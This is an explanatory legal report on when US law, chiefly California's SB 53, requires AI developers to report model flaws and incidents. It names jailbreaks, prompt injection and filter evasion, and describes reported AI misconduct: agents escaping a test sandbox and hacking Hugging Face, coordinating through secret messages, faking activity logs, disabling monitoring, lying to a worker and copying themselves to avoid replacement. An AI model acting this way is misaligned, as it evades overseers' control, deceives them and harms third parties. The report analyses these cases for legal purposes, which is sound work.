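# When US Law Requires a Flaw in an AI Model to Be Reported

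## What is a model flaw, and what do incident-reporting laws ask for?

An incident-reporting law requires an organization to tell an outsider, usually a government office, that something has gone wrong. The United States has many such laws. Banks must notify their regulators of serious computer failures, businesses that lose personal data must notify the people it belongs to, and publicly traded companies must disclose damaging cyberattacks to their investors. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws for the companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawmakers wrote nearly all the other rules without AI models in mind, so it is often unclear whether a company that learns of a weakness in a model has to tell anyone.

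A model flaw is a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that could let someone misuse the model or make it behave dangerously, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An incident is an event that has happened. Suppose a chatbot will help users break into a hospital's network if they word the request a certain way. The chatbot has that flaw from the day it goes on sale, even if nobody notices. If a criminal uses that help to shut down the hospital's computers, that is an incident. Most reporting duties in US law apply to incidents.

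### The AI terms

The models this report covers are programs like those behind ChatGPT. They learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and can answer questions, write software or, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can run it without the developer's filters.

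Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs with separate filters, and watching accounts for signs of abuse. A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Safeguard bypass is a broader term that includes defeating the filters outside the model. In a prompt injection, someone places hidden or hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then acts against its user or operator.

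A dangerous capability is something a model turns out to be able to do that could cause grave harm, such as giving expert help with a weapon or running a cyberattack on its own. It is not a malfunction. How much a jailbreak matters depends largely on what the model can do without its safeguards.

Security researchers who find a flaw commonly practice coordinated disclosure, meaning they tell the product's maker privately and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it. The agreed period of silence before publication is called an embargo.

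### Why most duties attach to incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) shows the distinction clearly. This federal law will require companies in critical industries to report cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes the trigger for reporting, which is an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes" a computer system or the information on it. A vulnerability that an attacker might use later does not meet that test.

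There are practical reasons for drawing the line there. A deadline can run from the date of an event, whereas a flaw may have sat in a model unnoticed since training. Testers also find jailbreaks routinely, and an emergency office that received a report of every one would struggle to pick out the few that mattered. A report of an unrepaired flaw would be useful to anyone who stole it, whereas after an attack at least one attacker already has the information. The offices that receive reports also mostly want them so that they can respond. A CISA official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) said that the agency uses them to identify emerging campaigns and warn potential targets.

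When a law requires reports of incidents but not flaws, the government hears about problems late. Congress has avoided this delay in some areas. For example, a carmaker that learns of a safety defect must notify the federal road-safety regulator even if nobody has crashed. California seems to have chosen incidents over flaws deliberately. In the findings that open the state's AI law, SB 53, the legislature explained that timely reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). That reason applies to a dangerous capability found in a laboratory at least as well as to an attack. Yet a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that narrowed some categories of reportable incident to "those that actually result in harm" and folded a separate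 definition of dangerous capabilities into the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

The California law also requires the largest developers to send the state periodic summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if no incident has occurred. A state office may therefore learn of a dangerous capability from a routine summary.

### The parts of a reporting law

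Reporting laws have much the same elements, and a company has to check each in turn to know whether it must report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, contains all of them and is a useful example.

Each law applies only to certain organizations. SB 315 and its California and New York counterparts apply to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserve some duties for large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. CIRCIA's coverage depends on industry and size. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). These groups only partly overlap. For example, a hospital whose chatbot leaks patient records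 is not a frontier developer, and the developer that trained the underlying model may hold none of the hospital's data.

The trigger is the event that calls for a report, and it can be hard to tell whether it has occurred. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a water utility operator who notices a control system communicating with the outside world when it should not. The cause might be a misconfigured device, a curious researcher or the start of an attack on the water supply, and nobody can yet tell which. AI developers face the same difficulty when a model behaves oddly in a test or an account starts sending strange requests.

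Many laws add a threshold of harm. The state AI laws mostly require death, injury or very large losses, and the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) depend on whether the event matters to investors. Under breach-notification laws, an unauthorized person obtaining personal data can be enough. The same flaw, exploited in the same way, can therefore be reportable under one law and not under another.

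The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length in hours or days. In California, the time runs from discovery. In Illinois, it runs from the moment the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. In New York, it runs from either such a belief or a formal determination, according to the text that the New York State Senate publishes as *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). If the time ran only from a formal determination, a company could delay the deadline by delaying the determination. A reasonable-belief standard mostly prevents this, but it also leads to reports that later turn out to be mistaken.

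Who receives the report affects what can happen next. An emergency-management agency can alert police and other agencies, a financial regulator can send examiners, and a customer can change a password or freeze a credit file. In Illinois the report goes to both the emergency-management agency and the Attorney General. All three state AI laws also provide a way for members of the public to report. An outside researcher could use it, but the offices are required to review only the reports that developers send.

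These laws differ most in how confidential the reports are. Reports under SB 315 are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act, but the agency and the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. California and New York have similar arrangements. But a company's SEC filing is public immediately, and a breach notice goes to the people whose data the company lost. These differences can matter a great deal when a flaw has no fix yet.

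The penalty in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Illinois requires every frontier developer to report, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, so a smaller developer that failed to report would break the law without risking that fine. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

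A company may have to go through this list more than once for the same event. The Illinois duties apply in addition to duties under any other law. CIRCIA will be somewhat less demanding, because a company that has already reported to another federal agency may not have to report again if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

### Six test cases

The laws are easier to compare when the facts stay the same, so this report uses six named cases, ranging from a weakness alone to a completed attack.

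1. Reported jailbreak. An outside researcher sends the developer a working bypass of its safeguards, and nobody knows of any misuse.
2. Misused model. Criminals use a model whose safeguards they have bypassed to attack another company.
3. Exploited assistant. Attackers use a flaw in a deployed AI assistant to take customer records.
4. Discovered capability. The developer's own tests show that a model has a dangerous ability.
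5. Stolen weights. Someone copies a model's weights without permission, and nobody knows of any injury.
6. Escaped test agent. A model under test enters another company's systems.

In both the reported jailbreak and the discovered capability, a flaw exists but no event has occurred. The researcher with the jailbreak can publish it or take it to a state office, while a developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own tests may be the only party that knows about it.

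In the cases of the misused model and the exploited assistant, there is a victim, but it is often hard to say who has the duty to report. The business that runs the exploited assistant may be a bank or a retailer that licenses the model from another company. Its customers' records have been lost, but the weakness may lie in the model, in how the business connected the model to its files, or in both. In the case of the misused model, the developer and the victim may have no dealings with each other, and the victim may never find out that the attackers used AI.

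The theft of model weights and the escaped test agent are both events in the ordinary sense, but they may have caused no identifiable injury. A harm threshold therefore matters most in these two cases. A developer would treat the theft of a powerful model's weights as an emergency, but the consequences may not appear for months, or nobody may connect them to the theft.

An escape like the test agent's happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment, connected to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, in violation of a state law against unfair or fraudulent business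 practices.

### The laws in December 2026

| Law | Who must report | To whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | An office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) | No; from January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | State emergency-management agency and Attorney General | No; from January 1, 2027 |
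| CIRCIA (federal) | Mostly larger companies in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors | CISA | No; awaiting a final rule |
| SEC disclosure rules (federal) | Publicly traded companies | Investors, through public filings | Yes |
| Bank incident-notification rule (federal) | Banks and their service providers | The bank's federal regulator; service providers tell the bank | Yes |
| DFS cybersecurity regulation (New York) | Banks, insurers and other firms that DFS licenses | DFS | Yes |
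| Breach-notification laws (every state) | Businesses that hold residents' personal data | The people affected and, in many states, a state office | Yes |

Of the three AI laws, only California's SB 53 is in effect so far, as of January 1, 2026. New York's legislature has since rewritten the RAISE Act to follow it closely, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, regards the three laws as a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Illinois's requirements for audits and published safety frameworks don't take effect until 2028.

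CIRCIA became law in 2022, but its duties begin only when CISA's rule takes effect. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still open on November 11. Until the rule takes effect, most private companies can report a cyberattack to CISA, but CIRCIA does not require them to.

Congress could still change the state entries in the table. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed preserving state laws that are more protective than the bill. The bill had not become law by the end of that month. By then, the Trump administration had tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative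 framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

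## Which model flaws count as critical safety incidents under California's SB 53?

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to Cal OES, the governor's emergency-services office. On the most natural reading of the definition in section 22757.11, a jailbreak, a dangerous capability found in testing, and a theft of weights that has injured nobody are not critical safety incidents. The state or the public may still learn of some of these through other parts of the same chapter, usually later and in less detail.

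### Who must report

Frontier developers include companies that have started but not finished training a frontier model. A frontier model must be trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on a broad set of data, produce general output and adapt to a wide range of tasks. A company that only uses such a model, such as a bank that licenses an AI assistant, has no duty under SB 53.

It is less clear whether a company that further trains another firm's model is a frontier developer. In AGORA's copy of the law, the computing total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A lawyer could argue that a small amount of extra training on a very large model makes a company a frontier developer, because the original run counts towards its total. The narrower reading is that the sentence stops a developer from splitting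 its own training into stages to stay below the limit.

The duty to report incidents applies regardless of a developer's annual revenue, though only large frontier developers face the civil penalty. The duty covers only frontier models. If criminals misuse a frontier developer's smaller model, SB 53 encourages a report but does not require one.

### The four kinds of incident

| Kind of incident | What must happen | Harm required |
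|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control | Control of a frontier model is lost | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

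The weights and loss-of-control categories do not use the 50-person threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk, so one injured person is enough for either. Property damage alone does not qualify, however large. For example, if a developer lost control of a model and it deleted a company's records without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet the loss-of-control definition.

SB 53 does not define loss of control. The best guide to its meaning is *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the month the bill passed. It associates the phrase with models that behave harmfully when no human directly controls them, and treats deliberate misuse by criminals as a separate type of risk.

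Deception is the only category that requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model deceives its developer, so it doesn't cover most jailbreaks, in which an outsider deceives the model. The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer can test for it without having to report every positive result.

Two of the committee's examples of AI misbehavior would not be reportable under these conditions if they happened the same way today. During testing, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots, and when the worker asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. It deceived the worker, not OpenAI. In another experiment, a model due for replacement copied its code to the computer intended for its successor. That was closer to subverting the people in charge, but it happened in research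 on that kind of behavior.

Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI includes a harder example. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this in ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether they had used deception or only switched off a control they had access to.

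The developer would also have to decide whether the behavior showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not specify a baseline for the increase. The baseline could be the developer's last assessment of the same model, or the risk the model would pose if its monitoring worked. Under the first baseline, a developer that already considered a model dangerous might report less, because the new behavior would add little to its existing estimate.

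### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster. The developer's work includes storing the model as well as developing, using or releasing it. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

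- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model's help with a weapons project therefore counts even if a terrorist directs every step. But a cyberattack that a person closely directs does not count under the second item, even if the model wrote all the code.

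Property includes intangible property, so destroying valuable data could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. The single-incident requirement could matter a great deal in fraud cases. If criminals used one jailbreak to run thousands of small thefts that together exceeded $1 billion, the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident, and the state could argue that they formed one campaign.

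SB 53 also excludes three sources of risk. The first is information from a model that people can find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of how a toxin works creates no catastrophic risk under the statute, although it might if it solved a production problem that published sources left open. The exclusion can be hard to apply when the individual facts are public but the model selects and combines them. A developer would emphasize the public facts, while the state would argue that the finished instructions were not available in similar form.

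The exclusion covers information, so it would be a weak defense if the model itself used a published technique to break into a computer. The other exclusions cover lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software when the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

The definition of an incident is also unclear, because it covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that could have killed hundreds of people, but the device partly fails and kills three. One reading is that the risk did not materialize, because it was a risk of more than 50 casualties. The other is that the dangerous event did occur and the three deaths resulted from it. The first reading fits the words better, since the number of casualties is part of what makes the risk catastrophic. But a developer that relied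 on it would have to explain to the Attorney General why it had not reported a chemical attack.

### The test cases

The reported jailbreak meets none of the four definitions. The researcher changed only the model's input and did not touch its weights. Nobody has suffered harm, and any deception was by the researcher, not the model.

The argument for reporting a jailbreak is strongest when it turns the model against the developer's filters. For instance, a researcher might persuade a model to write weapons instructions in a code that the output filter can't recognize. The model would then be using a deceptive technique to subvert its developer's monitoring, and the definition does not require that it do so on its own initiative. The developer could reply that the researcher was arguably conducting an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, since SB 53 does not say that the developer must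 run the test itself. It could also reply that it is odd to describe a model as deceiving anyone when it is following a user's formatting instructions. The developer's view seems stronger if nobody has misused the technique. If criminals were using it, the exception for evaluations would no longer help the developer.

When criminals use a model to attack another company, they do harm, but most such attacks cause far less than $1 billion in damage and injure nobody. A very large attack would still have to involve one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. If the criminals chose each target and approved each step, they supplied human oversight, and the cyberattack item would not apply. If they gave the model a goal and left it to work, the state would have a good argument that nobody meaningfully supervised it.

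The state could also argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control even though it obeys its user. The control-evasion item refers to the "frontier developer or user", so evading either might be enough. However, the definition requires the model to do the evading, and here the criminals defeated the safeguards.

If a patient died in an attack on a hospital, the loss-of-control category might apply, and its threshold is much lower. But under the committee's description, criminals directing the model would count as its overseers, however bad their purposes, so a developer could reasonably conclude that nobody had lost control of it. That conclusion would be less certain if the model had spread to the hospital while its users were aiming at something else.

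**Exploited assistant.** The loss of customer records through an exploited assistant does not make the exploit a critical safety incident, because it causes no bodily injury and almost certainly less than $1 billion in property loss. The assistant may have misled the bank or retailer that operates it, but the deception category covers only deception of the developer. That category could apply if a developer ran the assistant itself and a malicious email caused it to hide its actions from the company's monitoring. Even then, the behavior would have to show a greater risk of catastrophe, which a theft of ordinary customer data would rarely do. The law firm Goodwin notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk rather than more immediate concerns such as privacy.

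A finding that a model could help build a weapon or attack a power grid may show that a catastrophic risk exists, but the risk has not materialized. The finding becomes reportable only if the dangerous behavior is deception of the developer, and then the purpose of the test matters. If testers were checking whether a model would disable its monitoring and it does, the exception for tests designed to elicit deception applies. If they were measuring its skill at chemistry and discover that it has been hiding its work from them, the exception does not apply, and the developer may have to report. Two laboratories could therefore reach different answers about the same behavior because their test plans differed.

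A theft of model weights that is not known to have caused death or bodily injury does not fit the weights category, which requires one or the other. It does not fit the catastrophic-harm category either, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because a human took them and the model did none of the three things that category lists. The shorter deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death does not make the theft reportable, because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. The analysis would differ if a model copied its own weights to an outside server, because it would be evading its developer's control and might also be deceiving the developer.

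SB 53's whistleblower provisions, in the Labor Code, strengthen the conclusion that an injury is necessary. They have their own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". The legislature evidently knew how to include financial harm and left it out of the reporting duty. The wider definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, but it does not add to the events a company must report.

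A theft of model weights can become reportable long after it happens if someone is injured later. The question would then be whether the theft "results in" the injury. The answer seems clear if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital. If the thief instead sells the weights, the buyer posts them online and a stranger uses them to injure someone a year later, the developer would argue that too many other people's choices came in between. The state could reply that the release of the weights was what made the theft dangerous.

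SB 53 treats the last of the six cases, the escaped test agent, in much the same way if nobody is physically injured. However, the deception category needs closer attention in that case because of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Where a dangerous capability surfaces instead

Four other provisions of the chapter can lead to the disclosure of a dangerous capability without an incident. They apply mainly to large frontier developers and cover a company's assessments and promises more than individual discoveries.

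The first is the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews those protections before release or extensive internal use. The company must publish the framework and comply with it. SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds, so two developers may treat the same capability differently. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

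Information about what a particular model can do is more likely to appear in the developer's transparency report than in its published framework, which does not have to include it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also use the report to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical and safety document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as this report.

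A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in a model it has already released does not have to publish a new transparency report unless it substantially modifies the model. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as a release, so an external laboratory may know about a capability for months before the public does.

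Cal OES may learn about it sooner from the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must send the agency, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies in writing. On the default schedule, a capability discovered just after one summary might not reach the agency for nearly three months. The duty also does not cover risk assessments that concern only what customers might do with a model.

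Finally, SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, and bans large developers from misrepresenting their compliance with their frameworks. A developer can defend a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban doesn't require a company to announce a jailbreak. But if a researcher shows the company that a model's safeguards reliably fail against a request for weapons help, it can't safely keep telling customers that they work reliably. The claim may have been reasonable when the company first made it, but repeating it after seeing the researcher's evidence would be harder to defend.

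### Astra and the Critical threshold

In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI found and announced the kind of capability these provisions concern. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds and matching protections, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal.

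On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organizations.

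OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical designation on September 1, the first time the company had placed a model at that level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the computer running the browser. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to go from an ordinary account to full control. During another test, it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers.

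Astra's abilities closely match one part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A model that can attack hardened systems "without human intervention" could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and an attack on critical systems could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the designation was not a critical safety incident. Nobody had been harmed, and the experts testing Astra had asked for the attacks, so it had neither escaped their control nor deceived them.

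The same announcement contains an example of the exception for tests. OpenAI built traps around some difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the traps in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Even if Sol had used deception in those runs, the exception would apply because OpenAI designed the test to draw out that misconduct. It would not apply to an agent that did the same thing in ordinary work.

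SB 53 did not require OpenAI to make either announcement when it did. It did require OpenAI to apply the protections its framework promised for a model at this level. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using Astra internally, it also had to include a summary in its next submission to Cal OES. That risk was a real concern by August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The transparency report was due only on release, and OpenAI said it would put more detail in the system card then.

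Neither the August 7 nor the September 1 announcement mentions SB 53 or a report to the state. OpenAI may still have sent one, since the summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public-records law. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's public statements with its framework, but they can't check what it told Cal OES.

The ban on false statements applied throughout. On September 1, OpenAI said it believed that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It also reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% do not make the broader statement false, since OpenAI also relies on separate filters and account monitoring. But if the refusals, filters and monitoring were later found to have failed together, that would affect whether OpenAI could reasonably repeat the statement.

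### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework came just over a month after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said it was the first model the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. The model had passed the company's thresholds in three sets of hacking tests. OpenAI did not claim this proved the capability, because the tests left out many of the difficulties of a real attack, but it could not rule the capability out and applied the High safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI thus disclosed a possible dangerous capability in a release document, as SB 53 intends.

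The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its framework. The group said that a High cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

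OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the system card, but it also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

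The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The dispute is about the meaning of a framework that OpenAI wrote for itself. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI broke a promise that SB 53 made enforceable, even though no incident occurred and the system card disclosed the capability. If OpenAI is right, the card only explained a condition that was already in the framework. The explanation may instead have changed the framework, in which case OpenAI would have had to publish the modified version with a justification. A court would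 also have to decide how much benefit of the doubt to give a company that drafts its own obligations, and SB 53 contains no guidance on that.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, calling its safety promises deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, but none under SB 53.

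## Why was the Hugging Face break-in not reportable in California?

Cal OES considered the break-in to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. No injury is known to have resulted, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth, in which a model deceives its own developer, does not require harm, and whether the break-in qualified under it is less certain than the state's public comments suggested.

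### The break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own tests of how well its models could hack. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

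About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

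### What Cal OES said

At a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on August 10, Jonathan Snow, who runs the Homeland Security division of Cal OES, testified that the recent intrusions by AI systems had come to light through voluntary disclosure, not a reporting obligation (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's SB 53 portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that, as she had mentioned earlier, OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

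Snow did not specify which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan followed up with a list that seems to begin with the law's computing and revenue limits and ends with death or injury to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage, and Snow did not correct it. He probably meant the harm threshold. The computing and revenue limits are an unlikely explanation because OpenAI had told Nolan in February that it was confident it complied with SB 53.

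The harm figures in this list come only from the catastrophic-harm category, and the list leaves out deception of the developer. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also leaves it out, describing the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators and officials were therefore discussing the break-in without reference to the only category that might have covered it.

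A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true. An ordinary criminal who broke into OpenAI's payroll system, for example, would not trigger SB 53 unless the break-in led to one of the four kinds of incident. But the statement doesn't settle whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, because OpenAI's own frontier models carried out that attack.

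OpenAI did not classify the break-in at the hearing. John Lindsay, who works on its security engagement, testified that "loss of control" has technical and legal meanings and that the company would follow up after its investigation. Later in August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to similar conduct by models still in training or evaluation, which suggests it also thought the existing law had not applied. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company had declined to support the bill until after the governor signed it.

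### The categories that require harm

OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53's loss-of-control category did not apply because no one was killed or injured. The weights category would not have applied either, even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights.

The break-in fell outside the catastrophic-harm category only because it did too little harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and they evaded their developer's control. The definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct, but it also requires far more harm than the break-in caused.

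Whether a developer must report a test agent's escape therefore depends heavily on where the agent goes. If agents behaved the same way but entered a hospital's network, and a system failure injured a patient, the developer would have to report a loss of control even though it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the deception category. SB 53 has no general exemption for incidents during testing.

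### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that the break-in was arguably not reportable under the deception category. An incident must satisfy every element of that category to be reportable, and each element was uncertain in this case.

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the agents got around its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Getting around restrictions is not the same as lying about it, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Deceiving Hugging Face rather than OpenAI would not count.

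Much more about this became public in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent report. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a much clearer case of deception than escaping. If OpenAI relied on those logs to supervise the agents, faking them would be a deceptive technique that subverted its monitoring.

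OpenAI could respond that the agents faked the logs to get a better score, so they were cheating on a test, and a test's scoring system is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. That argument is weaker if the same logs were used for both scoring and monitoring. METR's findings can't fully resolve this, because OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been.

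The next element is whether the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The break-in began in an evaluation, but "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena noted that, as far as they knew, it was not meant to include an attack on a real company. OpenAI could argue that a test of unrestricted hacking naturally invites a model to defeat whatever barriers surround it. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exception is better, because otherwise almost any hacking test would cover almost any misconduct by the model taking it, and the words "designed to elicit" would barely limit the exception.

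The remaining requirement, which they considered the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk. Autonomous hacking ability makes an agent's actions potentially more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI models. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, and they thought it was far from an event that could kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property.

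There is a reasonable case that the break-in did fit the category, which depends on what the behavior demonstrates about risk, so the small amount of damage in July is not decisive. The break-in also revealed more than hacking skill, because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that no one had ordered and some falsified records of their own activity. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents "are now able to work around technical controls", where "now" implies that something had changed.

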